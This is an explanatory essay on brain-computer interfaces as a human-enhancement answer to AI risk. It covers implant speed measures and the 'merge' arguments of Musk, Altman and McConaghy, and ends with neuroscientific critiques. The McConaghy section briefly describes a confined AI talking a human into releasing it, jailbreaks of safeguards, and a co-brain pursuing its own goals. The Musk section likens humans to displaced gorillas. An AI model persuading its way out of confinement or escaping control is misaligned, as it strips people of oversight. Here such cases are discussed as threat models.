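# Brain-computer interfaces as a human-enhancement response to AI risk

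## What brain implants can do, and how their speed is measured

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or both. Engineers and surgeons have developed BCIs mainly for people who can no longer move or speak, but some technologists also see them as a possible response to AI systems that may one day outgrow human control. The questions are whether people could enhance themselves enough to cope with such systems, and whether implants are the way to do it.

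*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. *Human intelligence amplification* means raising people's ability to solve hard problems by any method, including implants and genetic approaches. Some of its supporters hope that more capable people would have a better chance of solving alignment. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, envisions *merging*, in which human minds and AI join so tightly that they act as one system. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Musk thinks Neuralink's first patient may foreshadow such a future.

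### From neurons to a cursor or a sentence

Neuralink's implant is roughly the size of a US quarter. Fortune (2024) reported that it has over 1,000 electrodes on dozens of filaments, called threads, each thinner than a human hair. An electrode, or channel, is one contact point through which an implant records or stimulates neurons. A surgical robot makes a small opening in the skull and inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. In many paralysed people, injury or disease has cut the route from brain to muscle, but neurons in the motor cortex still fire when the person tries to move a hand.

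Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that 10 to 15% of the electrodes yielded a usable signal in Neuralink's first recipient and 39% did in the second.

The raw signal at each electrode is a fluctuating voltage, which software turns into numbers. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a different implant, which a team at the University of California, Davis tested in one man. The system samples each of 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. It counts a spike, the sign of a neuron firing nearby, whenever the voltage crosses a threshold set from that electrode's background level, and it also measures the signal's power. For speech, it produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, a spike count and a power measurement for each electrode.

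A decoder then converts the numbers into an output. To calibrate a cursor decoder, the user tries to move towards targets at known positions, and the program fits a relation between the pattern of firing and the intended direction. Once that relation is accurate enough, the decoder can steer the cursor from firing alone. The user can click by imagining a squeeze of the hand.

Decoding speech takes more steps. As the user tries to say a sentence, a neural network assigns a probability to each of the 39 speech sounds of American English every 80 milliseconds. A language model uses these probabilities to pick the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Part of the accuracy therefore comes from the patterns of English in the language model rather than from the brain signal.

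Everything described so far is reading, which carries information out of the brain. Writing carries information from the computer into the brain by passing current through the electrodes so that nearby neurons fire. The investment researchers at Sacra note that Neuralink's electrodes can potentially stimulate neurons as well as record them. Delivering an AI's knowledge straight into the brain would require writing as well as reading, but all the speeds in this section are for reading.

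### How to count bits

The usual measure for cursor control is the information rate, or bandwidth, in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options; a choice among eight gives three bits. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, set out the standard test. The screen shows a grid of squares, one square lights up at random, the participant moves the cursor to it and selects it, and another lights up at once. After a fixed time the researchers calculate

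bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of squares. They subtract each wrong selection because, in real use, the user would have to spend a further selection on undoing it, as with a backspace key. If errors outnumber correct selections, the rate is zero.

Neuralink's version of the test, Webgrid, uses a 30-by-30 grid, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. With 900 targets, each net correct selection counts for log₂(900 − 1), or about 9.81 bits. If a user makes 60 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in a minute, the net is 58, or 0.967 per second, and the speed is 9.81 × 0.967, or about 9.5 bits per second.

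On the six-by-six grid that Pandarinath and colleagues used, the same 58 net selections would give only about 5 bits per second, since log₂(35) is 5.13. A user would probably make more selections on that grid because large squares are easier to hit, but the extra selections might not make up for the fewer bits in each. For the UC Davis participant, the faster device depended on the grid. On a 14-by-14 grid of small squares, he reached 2.9 bits per second with the implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. On a six-by-six grid of larger squares, he reached 1.67 with the implant and 2.59 with the eye tracker.

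### Cursor control in late 2026

The three participants in a 2017 study by Pandarinath and colleagues averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Neuralink's record, announced in early October 2026, is 11.32 bits per second, set by a trial participant the company calls P15. Łysoń (2026) reported in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that six participants set personal bests and three of them beat the company's earlier record of 10.39. If P15 used the 900-target grid, 11.32 bits per second is about 69 net correct selections a minute.

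Able-bodied people using a mouse typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink says that P15, who cannot use a mouse, outperforms most of them. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, cautions against comparing P15's score with those from other laboratories, which use different tasks and ways of counting.

The same announcement described a way to reduce recalibration, which may matter more in daily life. The signal recorded from a given neuron shifts or grows noisier over time, so a decoder can start making more mistakes within days. Neuralink's participants had been spending around 55 minutes a week on recalibration, mostly in daily sessions of about ten minutes. The company had gathered more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trials, most of them without labels showing what the person was trying to do. It used these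 recordings to train software that finds recurring structure in each participant's signals and passes a steadier version to the decoder. For some participants, calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for over three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier was still usable.

Neuralink also wants a model that pools data from many people, so a new user would not have to start from nothing. Łysoń notes that pooled models have not yet improved live performance.

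### Speech in late 2026

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink released early data from its speech trial. One participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, produced 75 words per minute in the first week after surgery, with 5.8% of words wrong on a 125,000-word vocabulary. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that Neuralink did not say whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading out sentences chosen in advance. Teams at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford had already reached similar speeds in 2023, at 78 and 62 words per minute respectively. Neuralink's result stands out for its low error rate, since the Stanford system got 23.8% of words wrong on a vocabulary of the same size.

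Implants that decode attempted finger movements on a keyboard are slower but can be very accurate. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

The best evidence on everyday use comes from a UC Davis study by Card and colleagues, which followed a man with ALS who used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job. Without the implant, he could communicate at 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse or 6.8 through interpreters trained to understand his remaining speech.

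Performance in the study also differed between tests and conversation. When he repeated sentences from a screen while trying to speak aloud, the decoder got more than 99% of words right, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he sped up to about 50 words per minute and accuracy fell to 96.5%. In free use, he rated 53% of sentences as entirely correct at the first attempt, fixed another 13% himself and judged 26% mostly correct. These ratings don't measure word accuracy, since he marked strictly and many of his sentences were long. The 99% accuracy and the 56 words per minute come from different conditions, so a summary that puts them side by side overstates the device's performance.

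The system also had practical limits, since wires ran through his skin to a cart of computers and his carers spent about 20 minutes a day setting it up.

### The claim of 200 bits per second

The highest figure in the field comes from Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second in two sheep.

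The researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of pure tones and recorded from the auditory cortex, the region that processes sound. A neural network then used the signals from 421 channels to predict which tone the animal had just heard. The bit rate is the mutual information between the played and predicted tones, which measures how much the prediction narrows down which tone was played. In exploratory sessions, the rate peaked with tones of around ten milliseconds. At that length, 200 bits per second is about two bits per tone, roughly equivalent to telling four tones apart without error.

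This is a sensible way to test hardware. *SONIC*, the preprint that sets out the method, treats the brain and implant as a noisy communication channel, and sound is a convenient way to feed information into it quickly. The rate also rose with the number of recording channels, which suggests that more electrodes would carry more. But the sheep results show how much an implant can pick up, not how much a person could deliberately send through it. The sheep didn't have to intend anything, whereas a person in a cursor test has to notice the target, decide to go there and steer, and each of those takes time however good the implant is. Paradromics' *Think Fast* calls the company's system more than 20 times faster than Neuralink's initial reported performance, but this compares tones reaching an animal's ears with choices made by a human.

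### Why the figures do not line up

Converting words per minute to bits per second requires an assumption about how predictable the words are. Neuralink's 75 words per minute is 1.25 words per second. If all 125,000 words in the vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry log₂(125,000), or about 16.9 bits, and the rate would be about 21 bits per second. Subtracting errors as in the cursor formula would reduce the rate to about 19.

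English is much more predictable than that. A listener who hears "can you turn on the air" can usually guess the next word, so that word carries little information. By a common estimate, English text carries roughly one bit per character. At six characters per word, including the space, 75 words per minute is about 7.5 bits per second.

| Speaker | Words per minute | Bits per second, all words equally likely | Bits per second, one bit per character |
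|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis participant, free use (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| Stanford participant, 2023 (江流川) | 62 | 17.5 | 6.2 |
| Neuralink participant, first week (江流川) | 75 | 21.2 | 7.5 |
| Healthy speaker in conversation | about 160 | 45 | 16 |

Neuralink's speech implant is nearly twice as fast as its cursor record if equal likelihood is assumed, but a third slower under the other assumption. The grid test avoids this problem because the computer picks its targets at random. Paradromics gives a rate of about 40 bits per second for transcribed human speech, close to the figure in the equal-likelihood column. The assumption behind the other column would give a rate closer to 16.

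Inconsistent reporting adds to the confusion. *A systematic review of research on augmentative and alternative communication*, published in 2022, found that 68 studies of communication BCIs reported accuracy, but under different rules, such as whether users had to correct their mistakes. Eight studies gave accuracy only for participants who had passed a performance threshold, and some others gave only each person's best score.

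### Restoring abilities and adding to them

The participants in the human studies above had lost movement, speech or both. The tests measured how quickly they could express an intention, not their memory, reasoning or ability to solve a hard problem. Going from under 7 words per minute to 56 changed what the UC Davis participant could do in a day. A healthy person has less to gain from the same equipment, because ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words per minute and someone using a mouse comes close to Neuralink's record.

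Paradromics (2026) says its purpose is to restore and enhance human capabilities, although it designed its first human study for people with severe speech loss. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients.

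## The case for merging with AI

Musk gives three arguments for putting implants in healthy people, and he often combines them. The first is that people without implants will fall behind AI even if it is friendly. The second is that people are slow at communicating information, and the third is that a faster link would help keep powerful AI aligned with what people want. Someone who accepts either of the first two arguments can still doubt that an implant would make AI safer.

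### Keeping up with friendly AI

At a Neuralink presentation in July 2019, Musk said, "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," according to the technology site Verdict. He said that with a high-bandwidth implant, people could "go along for the ride" and would have the option of merging with AI.

A year earlier, in the interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Musk had described what being left behind might look like. Once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small patches of jungle and into zoos, and Musk thinks people could end up in a similar position. Humans didn't have to hate gorillas to do this, so the comparison doesn't depend on AI being hostile. Musk also worried that governments and large corporations would have a monopoly on digital intelligence, and he wanted implants to spread it widely.

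In a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Elon Musk: Neuralink, AI, Autopilot, and the Pale Blue Dot*, Musk said that people will not be able to outsmart a digital supercomputer and should therefore join it. He doesn't expect implants to make people a match for AI, and he thinks most of a merged person's intelligence would be digital. The futurologist Ian Pearson went further, telling Verdict that merging is the only safe way to develop AI smarter than humans. According to Pearson, at least some people need direct access to the same intelligence as the smartest AI.

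### The slow link

Musk thinks people have already begun to merge with machines. He calls anyone who uses a phone, computer or watch a cyborg, because these devices store what their owners would forget and solve problems they couldn't. The weak point is the connection between person and device, because a phone's owner has to tap or speak every request.

Musk said in Dubai in February 2017 that the problem was mostly the speed of the connection, "particularly output", between the brain and a person's "digital version". According to the design magazine Dezeen, he put speech and typing at 10 bits per second and communication between computers at a trillion bits per second. He has since given other figures for people but about the same figure for computers.

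| Occasion | Musk's figure for people, bits per second | What it describes | Time a person would need to send one second of computer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai, February 2017 | 10 | speaking or typing | about 3,200 years |
| Podcast, August 2024 | under 1 | average over a whole day | over 31,000 years |
| Interview, September 2026 | about 100 | peak | about 320 years |

The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. An average of one bit per second is 86,400 bits a day. At one bit per character and six characters per word, that is about 14,400 words, which is plausible for a day's conversation. The 2026 peak is a high estimate of how fast people communicate, since even the counting method that gives the highest rate puts ordinary conversation at about 45 bits per second.

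Musk compares the mismatch in communication speed between people and AI to a person talking to a tree. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI would get "bored" waiting for people to communicate (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*). He used the tree comparison again in the September 2026 interview with China's CCTV Finance, saying that information passes between people and AI too slowly, however friendly the AI is and however willing to serve people (summarised in 每日经济新闻, 2026, *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强*).

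Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is close to the rate Musk gave in 2017 for ordinary speech and typing, so implants have yet to give healthy people a faster way to communicate with computers. 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledges a large gap between present devices and the interface he has in mind. Summify's *Elon Musk*, a summary of the 2024 podcast, says he forecast 10 to 100 bits per second at first and potentially a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. A megabit per second would be 100,000 times his 2017 figure for people but still a million times slower than his figure for computers. The strongest form of the argument is therefore that people could tell a machine far more than they can now, even if they never came close to its speed.

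### AI as a third layer of the mind

In the 2019 podcast, Musk described the brain as two layers. In his account, the older layer, the limbic system, produces drives such as hunger, anger and sexual desire, and the newer layer, the cortex, does the thinking. He called the combination a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it.

Musk thinks the limbic system is in charge, even though the cortex is the more intelligent layer. In his view, much of the cortex's effort goes to satisfying limbic urges, although the limbic system has no understanding of what the cortex does. His example is the vast amount of thought people have devoted to sex without procreation, which he attributes to a limbic urge. He also noted that people seem content with this arrangement, since he had met nobody who wanted to get rid of either layer.

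Digital superintelligence would be a third layer, as far above the cortex as the cortex is above the limbic system, or further. Musk sees "room for optimism" because the two existing layers work together despite the gap between them. If a simple system can set the goals of a much more intelligent one, people might do the same for an AI. When Fridman asked in 2024 what use a superintelligence would have for humans, Musk suggested that they might serve as "a source of will" (quoted in Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*).

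On this view, an implant matters because the third layer is currently outside the skull and its connection to the brain is slow. Musk expects the machine to do most of the adapting because he thinks the brain is not very plastic. The link would also have to carry information in both directions.

### The safety argument, premise by premise

In Dubai, Musk said that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep people in charge of an AI system more capable than they are. By 2024 he was saying that a much higher output rate would help align "collective human will" with AI. In September 2026 he said that any technology that speeds up human communication improves alignment between people and machines.

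He has not set this out as a formal argument, but his statements fit together as follows.

1. AI systems will come to out-think people in every way. (*AI*)
2. People will be safe only if those systems keep acting on what people want. (*AI*)
3. Slow human output is a large part of what would stop them from doing so. (*AI*)
4. Implants can carry a person's wishes out of the brain far faster than speech or typing. (*Engineering*)
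5. Large numbers of people can have such implants before AI reaches that level, or soon after. (*Engineering*)
6. An AI system that receives people's wishes quickly and in detail will act on them. (*AI*)

It follows that widespread fast implants would make people safer from AI.

Musk supports the third premise by comparing people to trees. He argues that the more a person resembles a tree, the harder it is for anyone to know what that person wants, so even a well-meaning AI would have to guess. The fifth premise explains his interest in robot surgery. He told Fridman in 2019 that implanting the device should be as automated as LASIK, the laser eye surgery, because neurosurgeons could never treat enough people by hand. He wanted a large number of humans to determine the future. He also wanted the interface to exist before digital superintelligence or soon after, because he expects events to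 become very unstable when superintelligence arrives.

He bases the sixth premise on the comparison with the cortex and the limbic system. Better implants would be evidence for the two engineering premises, but they wouldn't show that slow communication is what makes AI dangerous, or that an AI would obey a person it understood perfectly.

Musk also claimed less in 2026 than he did in Dubai. Solving the control problem would mean staying in charge of an AI that might not cooperate. In 2026 he assumed the AI was already friendly and willing, so a faster link would help it learn what to do. That reasoning also applies to any way of speeding up communication, not only implants.

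Musk has never presented implants as the only answer to AI risk, or as a certain one. When Fridman asked in 2019 which response deserved investment, he said that AI safety research was short of money and called for a government agency to oversee AI, though he feared that regulators would act too slowly. He put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with AI at "above zero", and joked that it might rise from one in a million to one in ten if the company made good progress.

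### What changed between 2017 and 2026

The central claim, that people are "bandwidth limited", predates Neuralink's public launch. Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* traces it to a 2016 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which Musk also said that making AI widely available had to go together with a high-bandwidth interface to the cortex. Ten years later, he was still making the claim and linking it to AI safety.

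Musk's timeline has shifted. In 2018 he thought a merger was probably about a decade away. In 2019 Neuralink hoped to implant its device in paralysed volunteers by the end of 2020, but Vance reports that the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had his operation in January 2024. In September 2026 Musk named biological enhancement as a field he favoured for the next ten years.

### From patients to healthy people

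Musk plans to reach healthy users by starting with medical treatments. At the 2019 presentation, he said Neuralink's purpose was to cure important diseases and "ultimately to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative ...", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*. He said treating brain disease and injury would pay for the work, and joked that superhuman intelligence could repay any loan.

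Starting with patients also makes sense for regulators. Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain-computer interfaces at Columbia University, told Axios that the US Food and Drug Administration requires an implant's benefits to far outweigh its risks. That is easier to show for a paralysed person than for a healthy one.

According to Ma, Musk would consider augmenting people without neurological problems once thousands of patients had used implants for years and the risks had proved low. Neuralink plans to take patients beyond normal ability sooner, by giving them a higher communication rate than people usually have, on the reasoning that the surgeon is already inside the skull. Blindsight, its planned implant for blind people, would start with low-resolution images. It might eventually offer sharper vision than natural sight and let users see ultraviolet or infrared.

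In late 2026 Neuralink's stated products were still medical. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis and blindness* (Priyadarshini, 2026) lists Telepathy, the implant for people with paralysis, and Blindsight. Musk also hopes that later versions will help people walk and use their hands again. *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reports that he promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities" one day. In an undated company update, transcribed as Metacast's *Elon Musk Neuralink Update!*, he said that the long-term goal was to reduce the risk from AI through closer symbiosis, and that this would take many years.

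### Sam Altman and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a different reason for merging in his essay *The Merge* (2017), which was to avoid conflict. He argued that two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so people and AI should become "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. He thought superhuman AI was inevitable unless humanity destroyed itself first. People could then either work out how to merge successfully or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer used. He thought merging was probably the best case for people.

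An implant is only one way to merge in this argument, which does not rely on bandwidth. Altman thought the process had already begun, since phones directed what people did and social media feeds shaped how they felt. He thought electrodes might come next, or everyone might simply become close friends with a chatbot. TechRadar reported that in 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly". His public emphasis has since shifted. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

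Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which emerged from semi-secrecy in January 2026. Its stated aim is to connect brains with AI to give people as much "ability, agency, and experience" as possible. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* reports that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. The deal valued it at roughly $850 million, according to press reports cited by TechInformed.

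OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that computing advances when people gain more direct ways to express what they want, and that BCIs will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". This is close to Musk's point about the slow link, but OpenAI doesn't present the investment as protection against AI. Alex Blania, another Merge Labs co-founder, gave Core Memory a reason closer to the idea of keeping up with AI. He expects very capable AI soon and thinks a device that helps people use it to imagine and understand more is as important as the AI itself, because it would make the technology meaningful to them.

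Merge Labs hopes to avoid pushing electrodes into brain tissue. Its first line of research uses ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, while the most ambitious current implants reach a few millimetres. Ultrasound alone provides less information about what neurons are doing than an electrode beside them, so the company wants to put proteins into neurons to make their activity detectable by ultrasound. Core Memory presumes that a gene therapy would deliver the instructions for making these proteins. The ultrasound device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain, and perhaps one day outside the head.

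Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in usable form. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years, and Merge Labs plans to test its technology on patients first. In mid-2026 the company was still recruiting for what it called a small team, and Built In Boston's *Merge Labs* lists 32 employees.

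### Trent McConaghy's race against AI

Of the proponents here, the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy ties BCIs most directly to AI risk. He calls his position *bci/acc*, short for brain-computer interface accelerationism, and explained it in a 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*). He thought that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond people in most domains, was three to ten years away. He argued that people don't give ants equal rights, and that a system a thousand times smarter than people might not respect people's rights.

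McConaghy argues for BCIs by ruling out the alternatives. A slowdown fails if even one country or company defects. A confined AI would talk a gullible human into letting it out, and one that had spread across many computers could not be unplugged. In his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he adds that safeguards placed around a finished model lead to endless jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past them. Giving everyone powerful AI might stop any one system from dominating the others, but AI as a whole could still overtake people.

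The remaining option is to give people hardware that can compete with AI. McConaghy imagines a silicon "co-brain" with more than a hundred times the storage and computing power of a biological brain. At first, the slow link between the two brains would limit how much of the co-brain a person could use. As bandwidth rose, the silicon would do more of the thinking, then nearly all of it, and eventually the person would run on silicon alone. McConaghy insists that this would still be the same person, much as a bicycle becomes part of its rider.

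McConaghy also hopes a high-bandwidth link would keep the silicon co-brain aligned with its owner. If the link stayed slow, the co-brain could become far more powerful than its owner and pursue different goals. He compares a fast link to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, except that one person would continuously correct one system. His aim is to align each co-brain with its owner, whereas Musk speaks of aligning AI with humanity's collective will.

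McConaghy also disagrees with Neuralink about where to start. Neuralink is solving the engineering first, then seeking approval, and will need public acceptance last. He would first sell headsets and glasses that need no surgery and do things people want now, such as sending messages silently or searching a recording of their own past. Users would then ask for more speed, which only implants or genetic changes to neurons could supply. He expects Western governments to allow these because of AI risk, or smaller countries to allow them first.

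Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, is working on a similar first step at Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Bashkansky (2026) writes in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* that AI should feel like an extension of its user, not a co-worker the user struggles to keep up with.

### Where the proponents have money at stake

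Musk founded both Neuralink and the AI company xAI, so he has interests in the proposed remedy and in the technology he says makes it necessary. Altman's position is similar. He runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI then invested in Merge Labs and agreed to collaborate with it on AI models for its research. The size of OpenAI's investment remains unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

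McConaghy's business is Ocean Protocol, which combines AI and data with blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. A longer version of his slides ends with human and artificial minds running "on-chain", so the future he predicts would need the kind of technology he builds. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose writing on exponential progress McConaghy draws on, became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, a start-up developing a BCI from inhaled nanoparticles, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026).

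## Doubts about bandwidth and about safety

Musk's point about the slow link assumes that people have far more to express than speech and typing can carry. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, even in tasks that need very little movement. If they are right, the brain itself is the slow part, and a faster link would carry little more.

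### A brain that runs at ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only differences that affect the task, so hitting a key harder than usual doesn't count. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, so they seem to rely on the predictability of English.

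Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and spent roughly as long turning it. If hands were the main constraint, the inspection should have been much quicker than the solving. Meister said in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

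Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
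| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The senses take in far more information than people act on. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the eye's six million cones can together transmit about 1.6 billion. People act on roughly one bit in every 100 million that reaches them. Neuroscientists have no good explanation for this, or for why people can follow only one conversation at a party.

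Zheng and Meister call the belief behind Neuralink "the Musk illusion". Because a person could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, all of them seem to be waiting to come out, but only one will. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around this limit.

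Critics object that the measure leaves out the signals involved in posture and movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, makes a similar point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. He also doubts that anyone can separate a slow "inner" brain that decides from a fast "outer" brain that senses and moves. But he accepts that the low figures undermine the idea that input and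 output hold people back. He argues for faster implants on the grounds that people want to see and move, and that a verbal description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for looking at it.

The estimate is also less precise than "10 bits per second" suggests. The highest rates in the table are about ten times the lowest, partly because researchers count bits differently. Zheng and Meister put English narration at 13 bits per second, a third of the figure for speech in 17 languages. A tenfold difference hardly matters when explaining a 100-million-fold gap, but an implant that made a person ten times faster would be a remarkable product. Their evidence is much stronger against Musk's forecast of a megabit per second than against a tenfold gain.

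### Thoughts that people never express

A supporter of implants can reply that all these tasks end in speech or movement, so they cannot show how fast people think privately. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026), a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, agrees that the size of any hidden stream of thought is an open empirical question, but doubts that it runs orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Brains evolved to control bodies, and their timing seems to reflect this. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet many of their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because the muscles those brains control work at similar speeds.

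Jiang also distinguishes detecting a thought from receiving a message. An implant with more electrodes might pick up a word the user considered and rejected, a movement they prepared and then cancelled, or an emotion they hadn't noticed. The user would still have to choose which of these to express and confirm that the decoder had read it correctly. Good prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, so Jiang expects real gains at first, then smaller ones as the time the user takes to choose becomes the main limit on speed.

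An AI could skip the confirmation and learn from the raw signals. McConaghy's plan for a silicon co-brain that its owner continuously corrects might work this way, if an implant could detect the brain's response to a mistake. The AI would have more evidence about its owner, but some of it would come from impulses the owner would reject on reflection. If the AI acted on every impulse, it would respond to its owner but might not do what the owner wanted.

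The other possibility is that an implant could give the brain new input. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but doubts that it could install a physical skill. A pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and ways of correcting errors. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts directly into the brain.

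Zheng and Meister's objection casts serious doubt on the premise that implants can transmit a healthy person's wishes far faster than speech. It doesn't refute the premise, because someone might still show that the limit is not in the brain by deliberately sending several hundred bits per second through an implant.

### What eyes, hands and screens already provide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised a different objection in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant, including internet access, by using an external computer with their ordinary senses and muscles.

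Bostrom put the capacity of the retina at nearly 10 million bits per second. This is lower than Zheng and Meister's figure for the cones because the retina compresses the signal before it leaves the eye, but it is still a million times the rate of behaviour. The brain also has a visual cortex that is very good at extracting meaning from what the eye sends. Sending more data to the brain would do little for thinking or learning unless the rest of the brain could also make sense of it faster. Bostrom argued that upgrading the rest of the brain in this way would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, and anyone who could do that could run it on a computer outside the skull, without surgery.

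He also weighed the risks of electrodes, which can cause infection and bleeding or move out of place. In one study of people with Parkinson's disease, those with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. A patient may accept such risks to relieve a severe disability, but a healthy volunteer would want a large gain in return. An interviewee in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on the ethics of brain upgrades similarly says that an implant that only supplies information would have to be much better than a phone, a screen or virtual reality.

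Musk can answer that Bostrom is mostly discussing input, whereas his own complaint is mainly about output. But for output, healthy people can use their voice or a mouse instead of having surgery, and these still work about as well as an implant or better.

Devices that read signals through the skin are a much weaker alternative. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second using a mouse, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on the same test using Brainfingers, a headband. The test differs from Neuralink's, so these scores can't be compared with the company's record. Low speed is also a problem for McConaghy's plan to win people over with headsets before offering them implants, at least if the headset has to compete on speed.

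Bostrom's objection weakens the case for implants as a way of keeping up with AI, though it would lose most of its force if an implant clearly outperformed hands and speech. It also raises a doubt about the safety argument, because a friendly AI that needs to know more about what people want could ask them.

### A billion to one

Musk's own 2017 figures, 10 bits per second for people and a trillion for computers, suggest that an implant is unlikely to let people match the speed of machines. If it made people a hundred times faster, they would reach 1,000 bits per second, and computers would still be a billion times faster.

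Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. At a trillion bits per second, one computer could send that much to another in about three hundredths of a second.

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on particular speeds. In his model, an implant can connect a brain to an external machine of any power, but the information passing between the two cannot exceed what the brain can process. He also assumes that any thinking that determines whether a person has really consented must happen in the brain. Adding computing power then makes the combined system more capable without increasing the person's capacity to make decisions. AI capability grows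 exponentially in the model, so it eventually exceeds the most a person with an implant can manage.

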